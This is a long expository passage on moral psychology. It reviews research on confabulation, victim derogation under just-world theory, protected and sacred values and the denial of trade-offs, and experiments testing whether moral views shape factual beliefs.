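Of the harms people cite, inbreeding is the most likely to be cited only to persuade. In Royzman and colleagues' interviews, 8 of the 21 students who condemned the siblings chose it as a reason, even though the siblings had used both the pill and a condom. Some may have wanted a respectable argument without caring whether it applied. Royzman and colleagues suggest, more charitably, that people sometimes cite inbreeding to explain the rule against incest, and then condemn Julie and Mark for breaking that rule. A student who reasons this way has no false belief about the siblings' contraception.

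The same interviews show why it is risky to judge people's sincerity by what they say under questioning. The students didn't mention harms they still expected because they thought the interviewer had ruled them out. Other people may think the interviewer wants to hear about harm and so mention harms they don't expect.

People may also come to believe in a harm that they first mentioned only to win an argument. *Stranger than Fiction* treats answers about Julie and Mark as confabulation, in which people sincerely give an inaccurate explanation of their own judgment and then adopt further poorly supported beliefs because of it. For example, a student who condemns the siblings out of disgust might explain that incest ruins relationships, and leave the interview more convinced that it does. The student's moral judgment would then have changed a factual belief, but only because someone asked for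 a reason.

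## Belief in a just world and the blaming of victims

According to Gray and his colleagues, people who see someone suffering look for someone to blame. Sometimes they blame the sufferer. The psychologist Melvin Lerner attributed this to belief in a just world, the belief that people generally get what they deserve. He thought people need this belief because they could hardly work towards distant goals if effort and reward seemed unconnected. Innocent suffering threatens this belief because it suggests that behaving well doesn't protect people.

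Observers can remove the threat to their belief in a just world by helping the victim. If they can't help, they may decide that the victim did something to bring on the suffering. Lerner (1980) thought that observers who find no such act may have to find fault with the victim's character instead. Observers can also keep the belief by concluding that the suffering served a purpose because the victim grew through it (Branscombe, 2015).

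Liu and colleagues' theory of moral coherence concerns people who change their factual beliefs to support a moral judgment, whereas in Lerner's theory people change their factual beliefs to avoid the moral judgment that someone is suffering without deserving it.

### Watching a learner receive shocks

Lerner and Simmons (1966), in *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"*, tested the theory on 72 women taking introductory psychology at the University of Kentucky. The women thought they were helping with a study of emotional cues. They watched on a monitor as another student tried to learn pairs of nonsense syllables. For ten minutes, she appeared to receive painful electric shocks when she made mistakes. The student was working with the researchers, the scene was a recording, and the shocks were fake. Anyone would have made mistakes on the task, so observers could hardly think she had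 earned the shocks.

The researchers then varied what observers believed about her fate. Some voted on what should happen to her in a second session, and nearly all chose to have her paid for correct answers instead of shocked for wrong ones. Only some of the voters heard the result before they rated her. Another group first saw the learner object to the shocks, then give in when the experimenter told her that the observers would lose course credit if she refused. Lerner and Simmons called her a martyr and predicted that observers would think especially badly of her, because suffering for a generous reason is even more unjust.

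Observers rated the learner on 15 scales, such as likable to unlikable, and the researchers subtracted each observer's earlier rating of herself from the total. Totals could range from 15 to 135, and a score of −20 means the observer rated the learner 20 points below herself. On a second measure, scored from 5 to 30, observers judged how other people would respond to the learner and how she would get on in life.

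| What observers believed | Observers | Rating relative to self | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their vote had won her a paid session | 14 | −5.07 | 19.21 |
| The shocks were in the past and she was fine | 10 | −11.10 | 18.70 |
| The experiment was over | 14 | −12.85 | 17.00 |
| They had voted but did not know the result | 11 | −25.18 | 15.27 |
| More shocks would follow | 14 | −25.78 | 14.71 |
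| The experiment was over, and she had suffered for their sake | 9 | −34.00 | 14.11 |

Observers who expected the learner to get more shocks rated her about 21 points lower than those who knew she would be paid. Observers who had voted to help her but were still waiting for the result rated her as low as those who had no vote, so trying to help was not enough to raise their ratings of her. This fits Lerner's idea that people need to know that justice has been done.

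On average, observers thought less of the learner when her suffering would continue than when it had ended. Later accounts often present this as a finding of the experiment, but the difference was not statistically reliable on the main scale. The martyr result is also uncertain. It rests on nine observers, who differed reliably from the group who simply thought the experiment was over on only one of the two measures. Some of the nine may have thought her weak for giving in.

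Lerner and Simmons also read the observers' written comments on the experiment. The 25 who criticised it rated the learner only about 5 points below themselves, while the 40 who commented favourably rated her about 24 points below. Lerner and Simmons concluded that observers had to condemn either the situation or the victim. But observers chose what to write, so the more sympathetic women may have both liked the learner and objected to the shocks.

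If thinking badly of a victim makes her suffering seem deserved, it should also weaken the wish to help her. *Justification and compensation* (1976) tested this with 136 women who watched a similar scene. Those who saw the victim suffer compensated her more than a control group did, whether or not they had already derogated her. Helping her first tended to make their ratings of her less harsh. So people can think badly of a victim and still believe she is owed something, which counts against the idea that thinking badly of her is enough to make her suffering seem deserved.

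### Blame and derogation

Blaming a victim means finding fault with what they did, and derogating a victim means finding fault with their character. "She wasn't paying attention" is a factual claim that could be false, while "She's unlikable" is mainly an evaluation.

Lerner and Simmons measured derogation and chose a task that made it hard to blame the learner, so their experiment gives little direct evidence about factual beliefs. The second measure comes closer to capturing such beliefs, because observers made predictions, such as how easily the learner would fit in with their friends. But an observer who disliked her might have answered "not easily" just to express the dislike.

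Blame is a better test of whether factual beliefs change, but it is harder to trace to a motive. Someone who learns only that a driver hit a lamppost can reasonably suspect speeding, even if they feel no need to believe that the world is fair. To rule out such inferences, an experiment has to vary how unjust the outcome is while keeping the evidence about its cause the same.

### Larger effects in older experiments

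*Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2020) combined 55 experiments on the derogation of victims from 1966 to 2016, with 5,947 participants. People derogated victims slightly more when the outcome was more unjust, by 0.15 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.27). Results varied widely, and in some experiments people thought better of the victim of the greater injustice. Published studies found larger effects than unpublished ones. Correcting for a moderate bias towards publishing evidence of derogation would reduce the average to about 0.04. Dawtry and colleagues doubt that the bias was severe, since 40% of their studies were unpublished and nearly half had found no significant effect.

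Older experiments found larger effects, but they were more upsetting. Lerner thought that a short written story poses little threat to belief in a just world and gives readers time to offer the sympathetic answer they think proper. To check this, Dawtry and colleagues asked 60 people to rank the emotional impact of nine ways of learning about suffering. Experiments that used the more upsetting ways found more derogation of victims, although the analysis could not separate this effect from that of the studies' age.

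The individual results suggest another possibility, that something about the shock procedure itself may have produced the large early effects. In all eight experiments where observers watched someone in apparent physical pain over a video link, the effect was between 0.53 and 1.69. People ranked witnessing suffering in person as even more upsetting, but the three experiments of that kind found effects of −0.25, 0.12 and 0.50. However, at least two of those three involved only minor misfortunes, so they are a poor test of emotional impact.

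Dawtry and colleagues then varied emotional impact directly. They showed 561 people either security-camera footage of a real robbery or assault or a written description of the same events. Compared with those who read the description, those who saw the footage rated the victim 0.29 standard deviations lower relative to themselves. When participants rated the victim without any comparison, the footage made almost no difference (0.04). *Derogating Innocent Victims* had proposed that comparisons let people disguise a reaction they know they shouldn't have.

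In a further experiment with 801 people, Dawtry and colleagues told half that the victim was a drug dealer whose attackers belonged to a rival gang. On a scale from 1 to 11, where higher numbers are worse, the footage raised the average for the innocent victim from about 5.8 to 6.6. The drug dealer's average barely changed, from 8.2 to 8.1. This time it made no clear difference whether people compared the victim with themselves.

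Nearly all of this research used Western participants, so the effect may not hold elsewhere.

### Guilt and distress

Observers who felt guilty about the shocks may have made themselves feel better by deciding that the learner wasn't worth much. Cialdini, Kenrick and Hoerig raised this possibility in a 1976 paper, whose title asked whether the effect came from a "just world or just justification". Lerner and Simmons tried to keep observers from feeling responsible, but the women had watched someone apparently in pain as part of their coursework, and the martyr was suffering so that they could get their credit.

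Guilt explains the martyr result at least as well as Lerner's theory does. It explains less well why the women waiting for the result of their vote rated the learner low, since they had just tried to rescue her. It also can't explain why people who watched old security footage of an attack derogated the victim, a stranger, since the viewers had no part in the attack. But that effect was much smaller than most of the effects in the shock experiments, so guilt may account for some of the difference.

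Watching someone in pain is also unpleasant, and people may come to dislike a person they associate with the feeling. PsyPost's *New study suggests 5 decades worth of psychology research on victim derogation* describes a study using emotionally arousing videos, in which just-world beliefs had no effect on blame or derogation. The researchers instead emphasised negative emotions and the wish to avoid them. They had not yet manipulated emotion avoidance in an experiment, so its causal role was untested.

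The case of the drug dealer is a problem for this explanation, because the footage of the attack was the same whoever the victim was. Dawtry and colleagues conclude that footage increases derogation only when the suffering is undeserved. However, people who had just learned that the man sold drugs may already have made up their minds about him, so the footage may have had little effect on their opinion.

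### Threatening the belief and measuring it

These experiments are based on the assumption that an unjust outcome threatens people's belief in a just world. Carolyn Hafer tested that assumption in 2000 with a version of the Stroop task, in which people name the colours of words and slow down when a word's meaning distracts them. After watching a film about a crime victim, people were slower to name the colours of words related to justice if the attackers had gone unpunished. Injustice was evidently on their minds, but it would also be on the minds of people who were simply angry that the attackers had got away.

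Other researchers measure the belief by questionnaire. Rubin and Peplau (1975), in *Who Believes in a Just World?*, treated it as an opinion that some people hold more strongly than others. Hafer and Bègue (2005), in *Experimental Research on Just-World Theory*, distinguish this stated opinion from a need to feel that the world is fair. A person may have that need and still tick "disagree" on a questionnaire item saying that the world is fair.

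The reverse problem arises when people who score high on such a questionnaire blame victims more, because they may be protecting their belief or simply applying it. Anyone who thinks that most people get what they deserve should expect a given victim to have done something wrong, just as someone who thinks most fires start in kitchens will suspect the stove.

Other moral views also predict blame. Niemi and Young (2016), in *When and Why We See Victims as Responsible*, found that people who put more weight on loyalty, obedience to authority and purity assigned victims more blame and responsibility. The finding fits the theory of moral coherence, but it is only a correlation.

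### Beliefs about what the victim did

In *Experimental evidence of subtle victim blame in the absence of explicit blame*, Hafer, Rubel and Drolet (2019) asked about causes directly. They showed 254 Americans a video of a distressed 21-year-old woman who had lost her legs and hands because of treatment for sepsis, a bacterial infection of the blood. The video did not explain how she caught it. Half the participants expected a second video showing her doing well, with advanced prosthetics, and back at school. The others expected only more information about her condition.

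Before seeing the second video, participants rated how likely various causes were, from one to seven. She could have avoided two of them, unprotected sex and a tattoo from an unlicensed parlour, more easily than the other two, a scraped knee and stepping on a nail. Participants who had not heard that she was doing well thought the avoidable causes more likely (3.44 compared with 2.95, or 0.38 standard deviations). In a second study with 296 people, the difference was 0.24 standard deviations. Ratings of the other two causes did not differ reliably in either study, so these participants weren't just keener to find some explanation.

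When Hafer and colleagues asked directly how much the woman was to blame, both groups' answers averaged only about 2.3 out of 7, and her prospects made no difference. Participants may have been hiding their blame, or they may not have thought of a guess about a tattoo as blame. In a third study, the researchers asked people what the questions measured. Of the 32 who saw the direct questions, 20 mentioned blame or something like it, compared with only 4 of the 32 who saw the questions about causes. Few people, then, were probably using the questions about causes to express disapproval.

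This is fairly good evidence that a factual belief changed, although not by much. Even participants who expected no good news rated the avoidable causes below the middle of the scale. The motive is less certain, because a student who goes back to school after losing her limbs sounds determined and sensible, and participants may have inferred that such a person would avoid unlicensed tattoo parlours. To rule this out, researchers could use good news that reveals nothing about her character, such as a large insurance payment.

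Hafer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bal and van den Bos with a similar result. Participants read about a car accident and estimated how much the victim had drunk, although the story never mentioned alcohol. They guessed more drinks when the accident more strongly threatened their belief in a just world.

In *Social Distancing From Innocent Victims by Spatial Distality* (2026), Dawtry, Callan and colleagues gave people in Britain stories that ended justly or unjustly. In one, a drunk driver runs a red light and hits Frankie at a crossing, and the police either catch the driver or never do. Among 109 participants, unjust endings lowered ratings of the victim's value as a person by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale but, unlike in earlier work, had no detectable effect on blame.

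In other studies in the series, participants showed how similar they thought they were to the victim in values or personality by placing the word "You" nearer to or farther from the victim's name on a screen. They placed it farther away after unjust endings. How similar two people are is partly a factual question, and whether the police catch a driver has no bearing on Frankie's personality. Dawtry and colleagues think this distancing protects people's belief in a just world by letting them see the injustice as part of someone else's world. But misfortune creates some distance even when it ends fairly. In a study of 900 people, participants placed themselves farther from someone whose stolen savings the bank had recovered than from someone who had suffered no theft.

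The findings on blame may differ partly because of the questions, since Dawtry and colleagues asked about blame outright and Hafer and colleagues found no effect when they did the same. The stories also differed in how much participants had to guess. They could only guess how the woman had caught sepsis, but they knew that Frankie was hurt because a drunk driver had run a red light.

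## Protected values and the denial of trade-offs

Observers who find fault with a victim avoid the thought that a good person suffered for no reason. Similarly, people who hold a principle absolutely may want to avoid the thought that following it sometimes hurts people. It is easier to insist that nobody should ever cut down an old forest when one believes that preserving it never deprives people of anything they need.

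Psychologists call a value protected if a person says it may not be traded for any amount of other goods. Such values are a problem for government agencies, which have to divide limited money among many good causes. If people are surveyed about how much a forest is worth, a single answer of "infinite" makes the average infinite.

### Rules about actions

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that protected values are rules about what people may do, and that the consequences of breaking them are secondary. They predicted that people with a protected value would be insensitive to quantity, so that destroying a small forest seems about as bad as destroying a large one. Such people would also care about their own part in the act, and refuse to buy shares in a logging company even if someone else will buy the same shares. They would think that the rule binds everyone, including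 people who reject it, get angry when someone proposes a trade, and deny that any trade-off is necessary. In five studies, Baron and Spranca found that each of these properties was associated with resistance to trade-offs.

Lim and Baron looked for the same properties in 1996 among 230 students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States. The students considered 20 actions, such as exporting toxic waste to poorer countries or putting parents in a home against their will. For each, they said whether they did not oppose it, opposed it unless the benefits were great enough, or opposed it under any circumstances. Only the last answer counted as a protected value, and students gave it more than half the time.

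| Statement about the action | Not opposed | Opposed | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is worse if twice as many people do it | 43% | 50% | 36% |
| It is wrong to invest in a company or government that does it | 34% | 51% | 84% |
| It would be wrong even where everyone thought it fine | 40% | 62% | 87% |
| People who say anyone needs to do it are just looking out for themselves | 60% | 60% | 85% |
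| Thinking about it makes me angry (average, 1 to 7) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

Most of these answers express moral views. A student who says that twice as much logging is no worse may know that it destroys more trees, but think that breaking the rule once is already as wrong as an act can be. But a student who denies the trade-off is making a factual claim, such as that protecting a forest won't leave a town without work or electricity.

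### Does a priceless value cost anything?

Someone could consistently say that nobody may ever cut down the forest and that people will be poorer as a result. People who deny the trade-off avoid having to say the unpleasant second part. Others similarly escape the footbridge dilemma by doubting that the man would stop the trolley. In *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, Baron uses the term "belief overkill" for this tendency to combine a moral goal with the belief that pursuing it also has better consequences. His example is opponents of homosexuality who claim that it increases mental disorders, a claim they don't need if they think homosexuality is wrong in itself.

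Lim and Baron's statement about self-interest measures denial of trade-offs only indirectly, because it is about the motives of people who defend an action. Students with a protected value agreed with it much more often than students who opposed the action less absolutely. But students who find an action outrageous may think badly of its defenders without having any view about the downsides of banning it.

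In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000), participants imagined being president of the United States and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief in Africa or the enforcement of laws against sweatshops. They could endorse the statement "Choices like this can always be avoided," among others. Participants endorsed it in 23% of conflicts between two protected values and 12% of conflicts between two ordinary ones, based on the 32 people whose answers to both kinds of conflict could be compared.

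People with protected values deny trade-offs more often than others do, but in this study they usually didn't deny them. Part of the difference may come from how Baron and Leshner defined a protected value. They also counted a value as protected when a participant said that savings large enough to justify a cut do not happen in the real world, an answer that is already close to denying the trade-off.

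The belief could also come before the absolute rule. A woman who sincerely thinks that nobody ever needs to destroy a rainforest can rule it out under all circumstances without giving anything up, and she might change her mind if she learned of a real need. In another of their studies, Baron and Leshner offered participants this explanation. Participants chose it in only 7% of cases, saying that they could imagine benefits great enough to justify an act but that such situations don't really happen. In 38% of cases they said they couldn't imagine any acceptable situation. Participants rarely based an absolute rule openly on the belief that following it would never mean giving up large benefits, though some of those who couldn't imagine an exception may have held that belief without putting it into words.

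### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "sacred values" for much the same thing, but emphasizes the community more. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that its members may not compare it with ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money, while a tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as one life against another.

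On this account, people reject taboo trade-offs because merely making the comparison is disloyal. For example, working out how many dollars a friendship is worth makes someone a worse friend. Groups differ in what they hold sacred. When Tetlock and colleagues asked student activists about buying and selling votes, body organs and adoption rights, socialists, liberals and conservatives were outraged, while libertarians were barely annoyed.

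If even thinking about a taboo trade-off is disloyal, people should condemn someone who thinks about it for a long time, whatever that person decides. Tetlock and colleagues tested this with 228 participants, who read about a hospital director. In the taboo version, the director can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that will save a five-year-old boy, or on things like better equipment and higher salaries. In the tragic version, he has one liver and must choose which of two dying boys receives it.

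Participants were most outraged when Robert chose the equipment and salaries. But even when he saved Johnny, they were more outraged if he had found the decision difficult and taken a long time (3.4 on a scale from 1 to 7) than if he had decided quickly (1.5). In the tragic version, however, they were less outraged when he deliberated (3.2) than when he didn't (4.4).

This suggests another way a moral view could lead to a mistaken belief about costs. A director who expects blame for considering what else $1 million would buy has a good reason not to find out. He could end up believing, without distorting any evidence, that the transplant costs the hospital little.

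The same budget decision can often be described as either a taboo trade-off or a tragic one. Suppose a hospital has $1 million left for the year. Johnny's transplant would use all of it, and so would intensive care equipment that doctors expect to prevent four deaths. The director's choice is a taboo trade-off when described as a boy's life against $1 million worth of equipment, and a tragic one when described as Johnny against four other patients.

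Someone who reads only the first description can say that no sum of money is worth a child's life, choose the transplant, and believe that the hospital has lost only money. After reading the second, the same person must accept that four people will probably die, give up the rule that Johnny comes first, or doubt that the equipment would save anyone. That doubt may be reasonable, since Johnny is certainly dying while the four deaths are only forecast, and hospitals do buy equipment that turns out to be useless. It is denial if the person would have trusted the same forecast when nothing sacred was at stake.

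Robert's story doesn't show whether people do this. Its two versions gave him different choices instead of describing one choice in two ways, and Tetlock and colleagues didn't ask how much good the equipment would have done. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same list of equipment, describing the choice in one of the two ways, and asking how many deaths the equipment would prevent.

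People also reject some taboo trade-offs even when they accept, at least hypothetically, that the trade-offs would do good. According to Tetlock and colleagues, most people who object to auctioning adoption rights insist that they would still object if auctions proved an efficient way to place babies with the families best able to care for them.

In experiments published in 2007, the anthropologist Scott Atran, the psychologist Jeremy Ginges and their colleagues applied the idea of taboo trade-offs to the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Israeli settlers and Palestinians considered hypothetical peace deals that required their own side to give up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Adding a material benefit, which in effect made the deal more taboo, made people who held the issue sacred angrier and more supportive of violence. They became less hostile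 if the other side also gave up something it held sacred, which in effect made the deal more tragic. These results concern anger and support for violence rather than factual beliefs, and a settler who finds the money insulting may still have an accurate idea of what it would pay for.

### Refusing to use a fact

An insurer might say, "Houses in that town burn down more often, but it would be wrong to charge people more for living there." Another might say, "I don't believe that houses in that town burn down more often." Both would charge the same price everywhere, but only the second denies that the risk of fire is higher there, and that denial could be false. Courts make the same distinction when they exclude evidence that police obtained illegally, even though the judge may be quite sure that it is accurate.

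A base rate is how common something is in a group, such as the share of houses that burn each year. Tetlock and colleagues call a statistic a "forbidden base rate" if using it to judge individual cases would offend a political or religious community. They told 199 students about an executive deciding whether to sell home insurance in six towns. Fires or break-ins damaged 10% of houses each year in three of the towns and less than 1% in the other three. Some students also learned that the high-risk towns were 85% Black.

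A questionnaire about race had divided the students into liberals, moderates and conservatives. When the high-risk towns were mostly Black, liberals rated the idea that the company should charge the same price everywhere 6.6 out of 9 on average. No other group averaged above 5. Liberals supported equal prices less when the high-risk towns were mostly white, so they were not objecting to risk-based prices in general.

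When Tetlock and colleagues then asked about reasons, liberals agreed more than the others that using the statistics would be wrong even if they were true, and that charging different prices would be wrong even if it made more money. But they were no more likely to dispute the statistics or to claim that equal treatment would pay off in the long run. The results only partly supported the researchers' prediction that liberals would use every available argument.

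This is good evidence that people can reject the use of a fact on moral grounds and still believe it. It is weaker evidence of how often they do so. The comparison involved only about 40 students, so it could have missed a modest difference in belief. The students also got the figures as part of a story, so they had little reason to ask who had collected them. In a real dispute over insurance, someone who dislikes a statistic can usually find a critic of it, or demand stronger proof than they would for an inoffensive claim.

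A second experiment shows that refusing to use a fact can have a financial cost. Participants played insurance agents in Columbus, Ohio, where houses had a 1 in 1,000, 1 in 500 or 1 in 100 chance of fire damage each year, depending on the neighbourhood. To make a fair profit, the company had to charge an average of $100, $200 and $1,000 in these neighbourhoods respectively, or $430 everywhere. Participants set a price for a homeowner in the riskiest area and then learned that 70% of the people there were Black. Of the 52 liberals, 27 lowered their price, compared with 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives.

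An agent who wants one price for everyone can admit that it adds $330 to the bill of each household in the safest area and still defend it. That agent refuses to base prices on risk but accepts the trade-off. An agent who says that equal prices will leave nobody worse off is denying the trade-off, even if both agents believe every figure in the accountants' table. So someone can accept a statistic and still be wrong about the consequences of ignoring it.

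In their last experiment, Tetlock and colleagues found people who did reject the claims themselves. The researchers asked 225 students about alternative versions of the life of Jesus. One claim was that if Joseph had not believed the angel's message that Mary had conceived through the Holy Ghost, Jesus would have grown up without a father and had a different personality. Christian fundamentalists found such claims much harder to accept than other students did, and were more outraged by them. But they had no special objection to similar reasoning about ordinary people, such as the claim that children whose fathers leave early develop different personalities.

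Fundamentalists' judgment about cause and effect follows from their belief that God planned the life of Jesus. If he did, Joseph was never likely to spoil the plan. As one of them commented, God "foresaw and foreclosed these possibilities." Their judgment therefore doesn't show that outrage over a sacred value made the claims seem implausible.

### How absolute are protected values?

Many people who say that no benefit could justify an act will name one when asked. Baron and Leshner asked participants to think of a benefit that would justify acts they had ruled out, such as causing the extinction of a species of fish. Participants then withdrew 17 of the 51 protected values that had been challenged, while unchallenged values stayed as common as before. In most exceptions, the benefit was of the same kind as the harm, such as saving more species than were sacrificed. Some participants may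 have changed their answers because the request made the researchers' hopes obvious. But in 16 cases, participants came up with an exception and still answered that no benefit could be great enough, so they can't have meant that answer quite literally.

People also apply absolute rules less strictly when the risk of harm is small. In another study, participants decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might do harm, for example by wiping out a wild plant. Some said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or was never acceptable. When the benefit was certain, these participants still approved it 43% of the time if the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, and 8% of the time if the chance was 1 in 10. Someone who thinks a harm is infinitely bad should reject any chance of it, because a government that takes enough small risks will eventually cause that harm.

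Because people might round a tiny chance down to zero, Baron and Leshner also varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125. People with protected values were less willing to accept larger amounts, and the amount affected their answers about as much as it affected other people's. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that quantity doesn't matter to them.

In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin (2007) found that the answer depends on how researchers ask about trade-offs. They gave 74 students three dilemmas. In one, a dam threatens 20 species of fish, and opening it for a month each year would save them but kill off some species downstream. Half the students read that two species downstream would die, then wrote down the largest number of extinctions at which they would still open the dam. The others said whether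 they would open it for losses of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species. In both formats, accepting more losses to prevent a larger one counted as greater sensitivity to consequences.

With the open question, students who held more protected values scored lower (a correlation of −0.57), which matched earlier findings. With the series of questions, they scored higher (0.38). Bartels and Medin suggest that the open question makes people think about whether one may kill any fish at all, while the series implies that some trade is acceptable and turns attention to how many fish survive, so the people who care most about fish try hardest to save them. Bartels and Medin compare this to a family heirloom, which its owner may refuse to sell at any price but, once decided on selling, will want as much as possible for.

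Bartels and Medin report Baron's point that the scores have another possible explanation. A student who says yes at every level may simply prefer acting to doing nothing, without weighing the numbers. But that preference would also be a problem for the original theory, which predicts that people with protected values are especially reluctant to cause harm by acting. In *Protected Values* (2004), Tanner and Medin did not find that reluctance either.

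People who allow exceptions to their absolute rules have less need to deny trade-offs. In Baron and Leshner's study of budget cuts, participants facing two protected programmes said about two thirds of the time that cutting either one to spare the other would not be immoral. Someone who thinks this way can admit that famine relief takes money from the enforcement of sweatshop laws, and then argue about how much it takes.

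## Testing whether moral views cause factual beliefs

People with protected values deny trade-offs more often than other people do, but some of them may have adopted the value because they saw no trade-off. In any survey that finds a correlation between a moral view and a factual belief, the belief may likewise have led to the moral view. Surveying more people doesn't resolve this, as a simple model shows.

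### Why correlations cannot settle the direction

Let m be how strongly a person condemns the death penalty, and f how strongly the same person believes that it fails to deter murder. Each may depend partly on the other:

m = m0 + a·f

f = f0 + b·m

Here m0 covers every other source of the moral view, such as upbringing, and f0 covers every other source of the factual belief, such as news reports. The number a is how far a one-unit change in the factual belief moves the moral view. The number b is the reverse influence, or how far a one-unit change in the moral view moves the factual belief. Substituting each equation into the other gives:

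m = (m0 + a·f0) / (1 − ab)

f = (f0 + b·m0) / (1 − ab)

Suppose that a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, so moral views influence factual beliefs three times as strongly as factual beliefs influence moral views. A researcher surveys many people and fits a line that predicts m from f. The slope of that line is the covariance of m and f divided by the variance of f. If m0 and f0 are independent and have equal variance, the slope is (a + b) / (1 + b²), which is 0.8 / 1.36, or about 0.59. If the researcher treated this slope as the effect of factual beliefs on moral views, the estimate would be nearly three times the true value, because most of the slope comes from b.

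More data would not reveal the mistake. The table shows three sets of influences that produce the same variances of m and f and the same correlation between them (0.67).

| a | b | Variance of m0 | Variance of f0 | Rise in m if f0 rises by 1 | Rise in f if m0 rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 0.59 | 0 | 0.74 | 1.76 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.77 | 1.34 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.77 |

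In the second row, moral views have no effect on factual beliefs, and in the third, factual beliefs have no effect on moral views. A survey that measures only m and f cannot distinguish these cases. It also can't rule out that a and b are both zero but m0 and f0 are correlated, as they would be if a church taught its members both the moral view and the factual claim.

The difference matters to anyone who hopes to change moral views by correcting factual beliefs. Suppose new research raises f0 by one unit and the change lasts. In the first row, m rises by 0.2, which raises f by a further 0.12, which raises m by another 0.024, and so on. The total rise in m is 0.2 × (1 + 0.12 + 0.12² + …), which equals a / (1 − ab), or about 0.23. A researcher relying on the survey's slope would have expected 0.59. Experiments that correct factual beliefs estimate the smaller number, 0.23, directly.

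To estimate b, researchers need to change m0 without changing f0. The second equation then implies that b equals the change in f divided by the change in m. But if the intervention that changes the moral view also carries information about the facts, f0 changes too, and f would change even if b were zero. Many of the objections to the experiments below are that f0 may have changed in this way.

### Essays that mention no consequences

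Liu and Ditto followed their surveys with an experiment on capital punishment. Participants reported their moral and factual beliefs, read one of two essays, and then reported their beliefs again. One essay argued that the death penalty is right in itself, and the other argued that it is wrong in itself. Neither discussed its benefits or drawbacks.

According to Liu and colleagues, the essays shifted readers' moral views in the intended directions and changed their factual beliefs too. Those who read the essay against the death penalty came to think it more likely that the state executes innocent people and less likely that executions prevent crime. Those who read the essay in favour came to expect more benefits and fewer costs. This is much better evidence than the surveys that moral views influence factual beliefs. A person who condemns executions only because they fail to deter murder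 has no reason to change either belief after reading an essay that ignores deterrence.

An essay can suggest a fact without mentioning it, though. Readers told that no government should have power over life and death may think of how often governments make mistakes, and wrongful convictions then come easily to mind. Readers told that murderers deserve to die may picture someone who plans a killing coldly, the kind of murderer most likely to be deterred. Readers may also take the writer's position as a clue. Someone who respects the writer might reason that thoughtful people seldom support a policy that fails.

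One such inference would have reduced the effect. Readers who noticed that a supporter of the death penalty never mentioned deterrence might have concluded that the evidence of deterrence was poor. Yet readers of the favourable essay became more confident of the death penalty's benefits. Researchers could make the writer's position uninformative by telling all readers that a coin toss decided which side the writer had to argue. They could also give the essays to people who have no moral view on the subject, though such people may be hard to find, and check whether these readers' factual beliefs change.

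Asking the same questions twice creates another problem. Participants who had just changed their answer about morality could see which factual answers would fit the new one, and may have adjusted their factual answers to seem consistent. A group that answered the factual questions only once, after reading, would have had less opportunity to do this.

Kahan, writing for the Cultural Cognition Project, treats Liu and Ditto's results as evidence that reasoning about consequences is more open to motivated reasoning than other kinds of moral reasoning. The essay experiment alone can't support that comparison. The essays changed both moral views and beliefs about consequences, and Liu and Ditto did not try to change beliefs about consequences directly to see whether moral views would stay the same.

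### Children left alone

In *No Child Left Alone*, Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka (2016) described five situations in which a child is alone and, within each, changed only the parent's reason for being away. UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016) describes two of the situations. In one, a 10-month-old sleeps for 15 minutes in a cool car in an underground garage. In the other, an 8-year-old reads for 45 minutes in a coffee shop a block from home. The mother is away because a car has hit her and briefly knocked her unconscious, or because she has gone to work, to volunteer for a charity, to relax or to meet a lover. Participants rated the danger to the child from 1 to 10.

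The university puts the number of participants at 1,328, while Scientific American's *When Can You Leave a Child Unattended?* gives 1,501. Participants thought all the situations were dangerous, with an average rating of 6.99 and a most common rating of 10. They thought the child was in the least danger when the mother had been hit by a car and in the most danger when she was meeting a lover. GBH's *Why do we judge parents for putting kids at perceived but unreal risk* (2016), an interview with the researchers, reports that ratings of how wrongly the mother had behaved followed the same order, from just over 3 out of 10 for the accident to nearly 8 for the lover. The journal Collabra later published a *Correction* to the paper. The University of California's notice of it gives no details of what changed, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

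Participants may have used the danger scale to condemn the mother. To check this, Thomas and colleagues separately asked people in their fourth experiment whether she had done something wrong. They expected that people who could condemn her there would have less need to do so through their risk estimates. In passages that Econlib (2016) quotes, they report that moral judgments instead affected risk estimates more than in the first three experiments, and they suggest that the extra question made people pay more attention to morality.

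This counts against the idea that people exaggerated the danger only because they had no other way to express disapproval. But people who answer two ten-point questions about the same mother may try to make their answers match. The experiments compared had different participants, so some of the increase could have other causes. In another experiment, participants had to list things that might happen to the child while the parent was away. Thomas and colleagues expected this to make moral judgments matter less, but it made no difference.

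A ten-point danger scale also has no units, so it is hard to call any answer false. Researchers could measure a factual belief more clearly by asking how many of 100,000 children in the same situation would come to harm.

### What a bad reason reveals

Several commenters on the Econlib post thought participants might have been reasoning well. A mother who slips away to meet a lover may be careless in other ways, and so less likely to have checked the baby's straps. In the model, her reason for leaving changes f0.

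Thomas and colleagues reply that a parent who plans to be away can take precautions, such as parking in the shade or giving an older child a phone, while a mother hit by a car can't. People who thought only about danger should therefore have rated the accident as the most dangerous case, but they rated it the least dangerous. This reply is strong but incomplete, because a woman lying unconscious in a car park attracts attention, and someone who comes to help may find her child. It also doesn't explain why people rated the child as being in more danger when the mother was meeting a lover than when she was at work, since she planned both absences.

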